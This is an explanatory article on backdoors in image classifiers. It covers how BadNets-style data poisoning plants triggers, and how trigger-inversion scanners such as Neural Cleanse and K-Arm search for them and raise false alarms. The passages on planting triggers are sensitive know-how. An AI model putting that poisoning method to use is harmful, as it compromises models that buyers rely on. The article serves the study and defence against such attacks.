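# Recovering trojan triggers from a trained neural network: search by optimisation and the problem of false alarms

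## Backdoors, triggers and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its buyer expects. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. One family of detectors uses the trained model to search for a small change to the input that forces a given answer, and reports a backdoor if the change is suspiciously small or effective. These detectors can raise false alarms because models that nobody has tampered with also yield such patterns.

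### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and puts out one number per label. In between lie layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets called biases, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the image and $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The final layer gives a raw score for each label, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

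Training adjusts the network's weights and biases step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in a large set of examples. Training does not check who wrote the labels or which features of an image the network uses to reproduce them. If a patch of bright pixels predicts the label in some of the examples, the network will learn to use it.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

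In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this indifference into an attack. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, gave the copies labels chosen by the attacker, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The resulting network behaves as if it contained three networks: one that classifies normally, one that gives the attacker's labels, and one that detects the pattern and switches between them. The attacker usually can't build it that way, because the customer has fixed the network's layout in advance. Gu and colleagues showed that training on the altered data finds weights that make a single standard network do all three jobs.

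Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and in some cases it was lower. At most 0.09% of the digits carrying the trigger failed to get the label the attacker wanted.

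They then tested photographs of US traffic signs, using three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

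Attackers have since found other ways to install backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls the BadNets method of stamping and relabelling images *dirty-label* poisoning. In *clean-label* poisoning, the doctored images keep their correct labels, and the attacker designs the trigger to disturb the features that the network extracts. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack called FLIP, which changes only the labels of the training images. An attacker can also skip the data and edit the weights, or build a hidden branch into the network's architecture. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, warn that searching for triggers rarely helps against such branches. When the backdoor is in the weights, the defender can search the finished model without knowing which method the attacker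 used, because the search examines how the model responds to inputs.

### Targets, victims and success rates

The target label is the label that the trigger makes the model output. A victim label is the true class of inputs that the trigger makes the model misclassify. In the traffic-sign attack, "stop" is the victim label and "speed limit" is the target label.

The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Images that belong to the target class anyway would inflate the figure, so *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves them out:

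$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

In this formula, x is a test image, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model, and t the target label.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of backdoor that a detector has to look for. A universal backdoor sends inputs of every class to the target label, while a label-specific backdoor works only on inputs from a chosen victim class. An attacker can train a label-specific backdoor by also stamping the trigger on images of other classes and leaving their labels correct, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger only on the victim class. Label-specific backdoors give the defender many more possibilities to check. A digit classifier has ten possible universal targets but 90 possible victim-target pairs, and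 the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of labels.

### The defender's position

Few organisations train their own models from scratch. They buy them from vendors, download them from public repositories, or adapt a large model that someone else has trained, and they seldom see the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this situation in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started to develop and test backdoor detectors. The programme concentrated on inspecting models after training because buyers often have no chance to inspect them earlier. Adapting a model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on clean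 Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs stamped with the trigger, while the same stamps lowered the score of a network with no backdoor by only 2.5 points.

Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that TrojAI detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. Childress and colleagues cite a commercial scanner that had raised 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, some of them for hidden branches in the network's layout. They add that no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate those branches. The case for scanning therefore rests much more on how easy the attack is and how exposed the supply chain is than on known victims.

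*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the basic search. It assumes that the defender has a trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean samples and enough computing power to run and modify the model. Shen and colleagues assume fewer than 20 clean images per class. Having the model means having its weights, which the search needs to calculate how each label's score would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

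The defender does not have the poisoned training data or any stamped images. They also do not know what the trigger looks like, where it appears in the image, which label it forces, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Buyers normally accept a model from a supplier if its accuracy on held-out examples meets an agreed minimum. A backdoored model passes this test because the examples are clean and the attacker trained the model to do well on clean examples. Gu and colleagues also checked that the bottom right corner of an MNIST image is always dark, so even a larger test set of ordinary digits would not have set off their trigger.

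A defender has almost no chance of finding a trigger by trying patches at random. Even if the defender knows where on the image the trigger goes, a patch of three by three greyscale pixels, each with 256 possible values, has 256⁹ possible versions, or about 5 × 10²¹.

A cleverer idea is to study the model's mistakes on clean images, which might lean towards the target label. Wang and colleagues tried this, but it consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier. Backdoors affect ordinary errors, but not in a way that is consistent across networks.

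### Patterns that fool clean models

An attacker can also choose a classifier's answer without a backdoor, by using an adversarial example. This is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Nobody needs to have tampered with the model, because the attacker exploits weaknesses that ordinary training left behind. The distinction Wang and colleagues draw between adversarial examples and backdoors seems clear. They write that an adversarial change is made for one image and does nothing to others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images and needs a model that someone has modified beforehand.

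That line holds for the most familiar adversarial examples but not for all of them, and counterexamples had already been published. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint overlay that would change a network's answer on most images. Their algorithm goes through images one at a time. Whenever the current overlay fails to change the answer, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the total back to a fixed limit. They set that limit at 10 for any pixel, on a scale where the largest value in a typical image is about 250. Across six well-known clean networks, one overlay per network changed the answer on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 images not used to compute it.

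Such an overlay still differs from a typical trigger, because it changes every pixel and the algorithm is designed to produce any wrong answer, not a particular one. Even so, the researchers found that one of the networks gave most of the altered images one of a handful of dominant labels.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed both differences. They confined the change to a patch, let its colours vary freely, and fixed the answer in advance. Their program looks for the patch p that maximises

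$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a rotation or change of scale t. The average runs over many images, places and transformations, which pushes the patch to work anywhere. It works on paper too. A well-known network called VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch lying beside the banana, the answer was "toaster", at 99%. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into images in the same way, did far worse than the patch. The researchers' explanation is that a classifier must settle on one label for a scene with several objects in it, and so learns to pick out the most conspicuous one; their search had produced something more conspicuous to the network than any real toaster.

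The patch meets most of the description of a trigger, although nobody had planted anything in VGG16. It is a compact pattern that forces one chosen label on images of many kinds. The program that found it did almost exactly what a backdoor detector does, adjusting a pattern by gradients until the model gave the desired answer across a batch of images. **False alarms arise because this search can also succeed on a clean model, so a successful search does not prove that a model has a backdoor.**

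Only history and degree distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial input. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas someone plants a backdoor on purpose. A defender who has only the finished model cannot see its history, and so has to assume that a planted trigger will be smaller or more reliable than anything found in a clean model. That assumption does not always hold, because some clean models have natural triggers, small patterns that force a label by exploiting features the model learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues write that if a detector finds a patch causing strong misclassification, the patch could be either a trojan or an adversarial example. The TrojAI test team tried to make the two easier to distinguish by training its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but false positives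 remained a major problem throughout the programme.

### Counting the mistakes

A scanner is a program that takes a trained model and reports whether the model has a backdoor, or gives a score for how likely it is to have one. A false alarm occurs when the scanner reports a clean model as backdoored or names an uninfected label as a target. A miss occurs when it reports a backdoored model as clean.

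Suppose a scanner gives four backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean models 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the defender rejects every model scoring above 0.5, the scanner produces one miss (the 0.3) and one false alarm (the 0.7). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but adds a second miss. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four backdoored models but produces two false alarms.

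ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 16 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored models at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four clean ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. That makes 13 pairs out of 16, or about 0.81. A perfect scanner gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

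TrojAI first ranked its entrants by cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors severely. A score of 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of about 2.3, and a score of 1.0 gives an infinite loss. Reese and colleagues recount that teams responded by clipping their scores away from the extremes and spending much time on calibration. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure, to reward scanners for distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones.

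ROC-AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are, so a scanner with a high score can still give mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. About half of the models that the TrojAI test team built contained a trojan. On 1,000 models split evenly, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would give 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only ten of the 1,000 models had a backdoor, the same scanner would give nine correct alarms and 99 false ones.

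## The basic search: finding the smallest pattern that forces each label

For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to images of all the other classes. This search is called trigger inversion.

The reasoning rests on a bound. If an attacker has planted a trigger for label t that works on every class, the smallest change that sends all images to t cannot be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is already one such change. With δ for the smallest change that forces a label and |T| for the size of the planted trigger:

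$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality is true almost by definition. The second is an assumption that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice, and that forcing an ordinary label takes a much bigger change. The assumption fails when a clean model has a natural trigger, because one of its labels then has a small δ too.

### The mask, the pattern and the objective

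The search has two unknowns. The mask m sets where and how strongly to overwrite the image, and the pattern Δ sets what to write there. For the pixel in row i and column j, and the colour channel c, the stamped image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0.25 moves it a quarter of the way towards the pattern's colour, and 1 replaces it with that colour. Each pixel has one mask value, which applies to all its colour channels.

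The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

over a set X of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model f gives to the target label. It is near zero when the model confidently assigns the stamped images to that label. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much success the search will give up for a smaller trigger. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts weights to suit the images, and trigger inversion uses the same calculus to adjust the images to suit the weights.

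The search allows mask values between 0 and 1, although attackers usually stamp their triggers with an all-or-nothing mask. A 32-by-32 image has 2¹⁰²⁴ all-or-nothing masks, too many to try one by one, and switching a pixel from 0 to 1 is a jump, so there is no slope to show whether a small change would help. With a continuous mask, the program can calculate how fast the objective would fall if any one mask value rose slightly, and do the same for every colour value in the pattern. It then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Wang and colleagues use Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each unknown.

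### A search over four pixels

Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model that answers with the target label whenever a score g is at least 0. In a clean model,

$$g = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2$$

and in a backdoored one, which responds five times as strongly to the fourth pixel,

$$g = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 5x_4 - 2.8$$

Both models score the unstamped image at −1.2, so this image alone could not tell them apart.

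Brightening any pixel raises g, so the best pattern is white everywhere, and the stamping formula becomes x′ = 0.2 + 0.8m. In the clean model, each unit of mask adds 0.8 to the score, whichever pixel it falls on, so closing a gap of 1.2 takes 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units. In the backdoored model, a unit of mask on the fourth pixel adds 5 × 0.8 = 4, so 1.2 / 4 = 0.3 units are enough. The smallest mask that forces the target label is one fifth the size in the backdoored model, and the detector tests for this difference.

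The example also shows that the L1 norm does not favour compact masks, and that the search can return a smaller trigger than the one the attacker used. In the clean model, masks of (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375) both have a norm of 1.5. In the backdoored model, if the attacker trained with a fully white fourth pixel, a trigger of norm 1, the search would still return 0.3, because a light grey stamp is enough to change the label.

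### Keeping success above 99%

A fixed λ would not suit every label. Suppose the four-pixel model has one other label, whose score is always 0, so that the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−g)). At the start of the search, adding mask reduces this loss by about 0.61 per unit in the clean model and 3.07 per unit in the backdoored one. With λ = 1, the penalty exceeds this reduction in the clean model, so the best mask is empty. In the backdoored model, the same λ gives a mask of size about 0.57, nearly twice the size needed to force the label.

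Wang and colleagues therefore change λ as the search runs, so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images. The published code for the search, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts with λ at zero, so it first searches for any pattern that works, however large. Once success has stayed at 99% or more for ten steps in a row, the code sets λ to a small starting value. From then on, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row, which shrinks the mask, and divides λ by about 1.8 after ten steps in a row below 99%, which lets the mask grow again. The program keeps the smallest mask that has passed 99% so far. It stops early once λ has moved both up and down and 20 steps have passed without the best mask shrinking by more than 1%. Both mask and pattern pass through a tanh function, an S-shaped curve that keeps their values in the permitted range.

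The search produces one mask for each of the N labels, and an outlier test then checks whether any mask is unusually small. The success rates do not help here, because the rule for λ pushes them all towards the same figure. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of the image-and-text model CLIP and found that the recovered trigger for the target class worked on 99.3% to 99.6% of images in four kinds of backdoored model, and on 99.6% in a clean model. The mask sizes differed, ranging from 575 to 4,896 in the backdoored models, compared with 9,875 in the clean one.

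Gradient descent also does not guarantee the smallest mask. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of this problem to multiplying the mask by the pattern in the stamping formula. The slope for a pixel's colour is proportional to its mask value, and the slope for its mask value is proportional to the difference between the pattern's colour and the image's. A small mask value can therefore slow changes to the colour, and a small colour difference can slow changes to the mask value. The search can then settle in a local optimum, where no small step helps although a better solution exists elsewhere.

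Tao and colleagues ran the search ten times on a clean classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to find a trigger that makes the classifier label planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1. One such trigger altered 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. When the researchers removed its changes one by one, starting with the faintest, the success rate began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels were left, so the trigger still depended on those small changes. Their own method replaces the mask with two variables per pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. It found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked 83% of the time. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was also 2.15 times faster. A mask norm from Neural Cleanse is therefore an upper estimate of the smallest possible trigger size,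 and the overestimate may vary from label to label.

### How closely recovered triggers match the planted ones

Wang and colleagues tested the search on six backdoored models whose triggers they knew. They made four with the BadNets method, stamping a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two were face recognition models from the inventors of Trojan Attack, a method in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. For a solid trigger, the mask norm is the number of pixels it covers.

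| Model | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were no longer white. In the Trojan Attack models it appeared somewhere else and looked different. All six recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones.

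The last column compares the neurons that the planted and recovered triggers activate. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly they responded to stamped images than to clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% to zero. They listed the top 1% for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. On the traffic-sign model, the score of 0.892 means that about 94% of each list appears on the other. On the Trojan Attack models, only about a fifth of each list does.

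A second measurement supports this. In the BadNets models, the neurons that matter most to the backdoor responded 74% to 89% as strongly to the recovered trigger as to the planted one. In the Trojan Attack models they responded about half as strongly, which was still well above their response to clean images. The recovered trigger therefore does activate the backdoor, but in a partly different way from the planted one.

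The difference between the recovered trigger and the attacker's original matters when a defender uses the recovered one to repair the network. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Trojan Square model, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time.

### Why the search finds a working pattern and not always the attacker's

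The objective favours any small pattern that forces the label, without reference to the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the best pattern differs from the planted one. The network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so a slightly different form can be more effective. The penalty on size also removes any pixels that aren't needed to force the label. In the four-pixel model, for example, the search found a mask of norm 0.3 in place of a trigger of norm 1.

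The starting point of the search also affects the result. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, planted random two-by-two-pixel triggers in ten traffic-sign models and ran their own version of the search 50 times on each, from different starting values. The recovered patches usually fell into four to six distinct clusters per model. All of them forced the target label about equally well, but only some resembled the original. In the researchers' explanation, the network has to give one label to two very different groups of images, the genuine members of the target class and the stamped images, and further patterns in the space between them also lead to that label. They report that the closest of the 50 patches was almost identical to the planted trigger, but a defender could not pick it out without knowing the original.

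*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in terms of the network's features. The network's early layers turn pixels into features, and a backdoor makes a region of feature space lead to the target label. Many different pixel patterns produce features in that region.

An attacker may also plant several triggers for one label. Wang and colleagues planted nine in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. One run of the search recovered only one of them, so they had to retrain the model to ignore that trigger and search again. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

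These problems don't prevent detection, because a defender who wants to know whether label t is unusually easy to force can use any small pattern that forces it. But they make the recovered pattern's appearance weak evidence for or against a backdoor. An odd-looking patch may come from a real backdoor, and the defender has no original to compare it with.

### What the search costs

The search has to run once for every label. On a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total. For the larger Trojan Attack models, which have 2,622 labels, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

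Their shortcut relies on the search finding a rough solution within a few steps and then refining it. They ran all 1,283 searches in parallel and tracked which 100 labels had the smallest masks. After about ten steps, some 80 of the 100 stayed on the list from one step to the next. They stopped there, after 35 minutes, and finished the search only for those 100 labels and another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours, 75% less than without the shortcut, and still flagged the infected label.

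Label-specific backdoors take far longer to find. A search that averages over all classes can miss them, so the defender has to search every pair of victim and target labels separately, which multiplies the work by roughly the number of labels, N. At 14.6 seconds a pair, searching the face model with 1,283 labels would take about 278 days. Wang and colleagues showed that the pairwise search works on MNIST and suggested that a divide-and-conquer scheme could cut the extra factor from N to log N, but they did not test one.

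Harikumar and colleagues search for a trigger without specifying a target label, so they don't need to loop over labels. They look for a patch that makes the model's outputs on all stamped images as similar as possible, because a universal trigger sends every image to the same label. Scanning ten traffic-sign models took about two hours, against more than nine for Neural Cleanse. The method depends on a trigger that works on every class, so it offers no obvious help with label-specific backdoors.

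### K-Arm: labels as competing candidates

Early stopping can discard the right label. Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored TrojAI model with 14 labels, where the time limit meant they could keep only the five most promising labels after ten steps. The true target still had a larger mask than most of the others at that point, so the scan dropped it and missed the backdoor.

Their method, K-Arm, never permanently drops a label. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide them between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. Here each "arm" is a candidate backdoor. A model with N labels has N arms for universal backdoors and N(N − 1) for label-specific ones, or N² in total.

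One round of work on an arm runs the Neural Cleanse search until it finds a smaller mask than before that still succeeds on at least 99% of images, or gives up after ten passes through the data. Every arm first gets two rounds as a warm-up. After that the scheduler picks one arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the arm with the highest score

$$A(l) = \frac{\lVert M_1(l)\rVert_1 - \lVert M(l)\rVert_1}{\mathrm{tm}(l)} + \frac{\beta}{\lVert M(l)\rVert_1}$$

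where M₁ is the first working mask for arm l, M is the current one, tm is the time spent on the arm so far, and β is 100,000. The first term is the speed at which the mask has been shrinking. (The formula as Shen and colleagues print it subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise progress; the order here follows their description of the term as a reduction rate.) The second term is large when the mask is small.

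Suppose that after 20 seconds each, the mask for label A has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,900 and the mask for label B from 4,000 to 2,500. A scores 5 + 53 = 58 and B scores 75 + 40 = 115, so the scheduler continues with B, even though B's mask is still larger. If B's mask has shrunk to 200 after 100 seconds, its score is 38 + 500 = 538, nearly all of it from the second term, which measures size. As the scan goes on, the score depends less on speed and more on size. The scan stops when it finds a small enough mask or runs out of time.

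Shen and colleagues also worked out the expected time to finish the true target:

$$E[T] = 2Kt + \frac{(R-2)\,t}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon/K}$$

Here K is the number of arms, t the time for one round, R the number of rounds the target needs, ε the chance of a random pick (0.3), and p the chance that the score points to the right arm. With 400 arms, 20 rounds and p at 0.5, the formula gives about 851 rounds of work, compared with 8,000 for searching every arm to the end. The formula treats p as constant, which is optimistic because early stopping fails when the target looks unpromising at first. It also applies only to backdoored models, since a clean model has no target.

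Of those 851 rounds, 800 are warm-up, so Shen and colleagues added a pre-screening step that removes most arms before the search begins. A network trained on stamped images learns to associate the victim class's ordinary features with the target label, so it tends to score the target fairly high even on clean victim images. Pre-screening keeps a victim-target pair only if the target's score ranks in the top quarter of labels on at least 90% of the victim's clean images. For universal backdoors on ImageNet models, a looser version of the rule cut 1,000 arms to 20.

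The table gives average scanning time and accuracy on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds, excluding those whose trigger was an image filter. Round 1 models had five labels and only universal backdoors. Round 2 introduced label-specific backdoors and models with up to 25 labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 s, 72% | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
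| Neural Cleanse, early stopping | 508 s, 71% | 3,708 s, 51% | 3,483 s, 58% | 3,210 s, 55% |
| K-Arm | 276 s, 90% | 1,957 s, 76% | 1,740 s, 79% | 1,624 s, 82% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | not run | 141 s, 75% | 166 s, 79% | 111 s, 80% |

Adding a score that compares each trigger with the one for the reverse direction raised accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 to about 90%, with each model taking 204 to 341 seconds. On 14 ImageNet models, half of them with universal backdoors, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model, while K-Arm with pre-screening took under four minutes.

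Pre-screening can discard the true pair. This happened in one round 4 model, where the target's score ranked in the top quarter on only 60% of the victim's images, and the scan passed the model as clean. Even without such errors, the true target did not have the smallest mask in about 10% of a sample of backdoored models. Searches can also be slow despite scheduling. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) uses K-Arm's scheduler for a more elaborate search and still reports an average of about two and a half hours for a model trained on ImageNet pictures. Reese and colleagues list heavy computation and the need for careful tuning among the main limitations of trigger inversion.

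K-Arm is more accurate than Neural Cleanse, which is surprising because Neural Cleanse searches every label to the end and so should miss nothing. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to this exhaustive search. The longer a scanner works on a clean label, the smaller the pattern it finds, and many of these patterns are natural features of the target class that are small enough to pass for a planted trigger. K-Arm moves on when the search on a label stops making progress, so it produces fewer of these false alarms.

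## Turning trigger sizes into a verdict: outlier tests and their assumptions

The search gives the defender one mask norm per label but no obvious threshold below which a norm is suspicious. A norm of 40 may be tiny for one network and ordinary for another, because typical norms depend on image size, the number of labels and how the model was trained. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask norms of a single model's labels with one another.

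### The anomaly index

To judge whether a mask is unusually small, the defender needs a typical size and a typical spread. The mean and standard deviation are the usual choices, but one extreme value distorts both. Suppose five labels have masks of size 16, 50, 60, 64 and 70, and the first label is infected. The mean is 52 and the standard deviation is 21.4, so the infected label is only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, partly because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation.

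Wang and colleagues use medians instead. The median size of the five masks is 60. The sizes differ from it by 44, 10, 0, 4 and 10, and the median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. Shrinking the infected label's mask from 16 to 1 would change neither the median nor the MAD.

In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 times the standard deviation, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation. With $s_t$ for the mask norm of label t, the anomaly index is

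$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

In the example, the infected label scores 44 / 14.8, or about 3.0. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because a large mask only means that the label is hard to force.

The 43 masks for the backdoored traffic-sign model released with the Neural Cleanse code have a median norm of 64.47 and a MAD of 8.93, which scaling raises to 13.24. Label 33 has a norm of 16.12, so its index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. The cut-off is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, and label 33 is the only one below it.

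Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that an index above 3 indicates a more than 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These percentages are actually the shares of a normal distribution that lie within two and three standard deviations of the centre, so they measure how often an ordinary label stays inside the limit. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the scanner tested.

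### Results on the first six models

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In every backdoored model, the infected label's mask was much smaller than the smallest mask of any uninfected label. However, there were only five clean models, because both Trojan Attack models started from the same clean network. That is thin evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still pass all five about one time in 20.

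The test was less accurate at identifying the infected label. Among the 1,283 labels in the YouTube Face model, it flagged the infected label and 23 uninfected ones. In Trojan Square, it flagged one uninfected label. The shortened scan of YouTube Face, which finishes the search for only 200 labels, flagged nine uninfected labels, although the infected label's index was almost unchanged (3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan).

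Wang and colleagues reply that these extra labels are not a problem in practice. The test flags them because they really are easier to force than the others, and the user should know that. Retraining the model to resist the recovered patterns also deals with the extra labels, and it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a fair answer for a user who plans to repair the model anyway, but it is less helpful to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, because the test would also flag a clean model with one vulnerable label.

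### How often clean labels cross the line

Every label in a clean model is another opportunity for a false alarm. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean label would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre with probability 0.0228. The chance that at least one of N labels does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^N$$

This calculation, which is not in the Neural Cleanse paper, gives 21% for a model with 10 labels and 63% for one with 43. Under these assumptions, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall below the line, so the 23 extra labels in the YouTube Face model are no more than chance would produce.

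Under the same assumptions, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per model would require a threshold of about 2.6 for 10 labels, 3.0 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The infected label in YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels, scored 3.91, so the corrected test would have narrowly missed it.

Real mask sizes are not normally distributed, though, as the clean models in the 2019 tests show. A clean model with 1,283 normally distributed masks would almost certainly have at least one label with an index above 2, but the clean YouTube Face model had none. One possible reason is that a mask norm cannot fall below zero. The index of a small mask therefore cannot exceed the median divided by the scaled MAD, which is 4.9 in the traffic-sign example. If a model's masks vary so much that the scaled MAD is more than half the median, no small mask can reach an index of 2, even if it comes from a real trigger.

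Later researchers ran Neural Cleanse on larger groups of clean models. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) trained 25 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried four versions of the method, with different penalties and success targets. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports results for ten clean traffic-sign models. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) trained ten clean models for each of three tasks and scanned each model five times from different starting points. The table compares the false-alarm rates from these studies with the rates calculated above.

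| Test | Labels | Calculated rate | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues | 10 | 21% | 4% to 28% |
| CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | 10 | 21% | 28% |
| Traffic signs, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* | 43 | 63% | 60% |
| Traffic signs, Yang and colleagues | 43 | 63% | 38% |
| TinyImageNet subset, Yang and colleagues | 40 | 60% | 90% |

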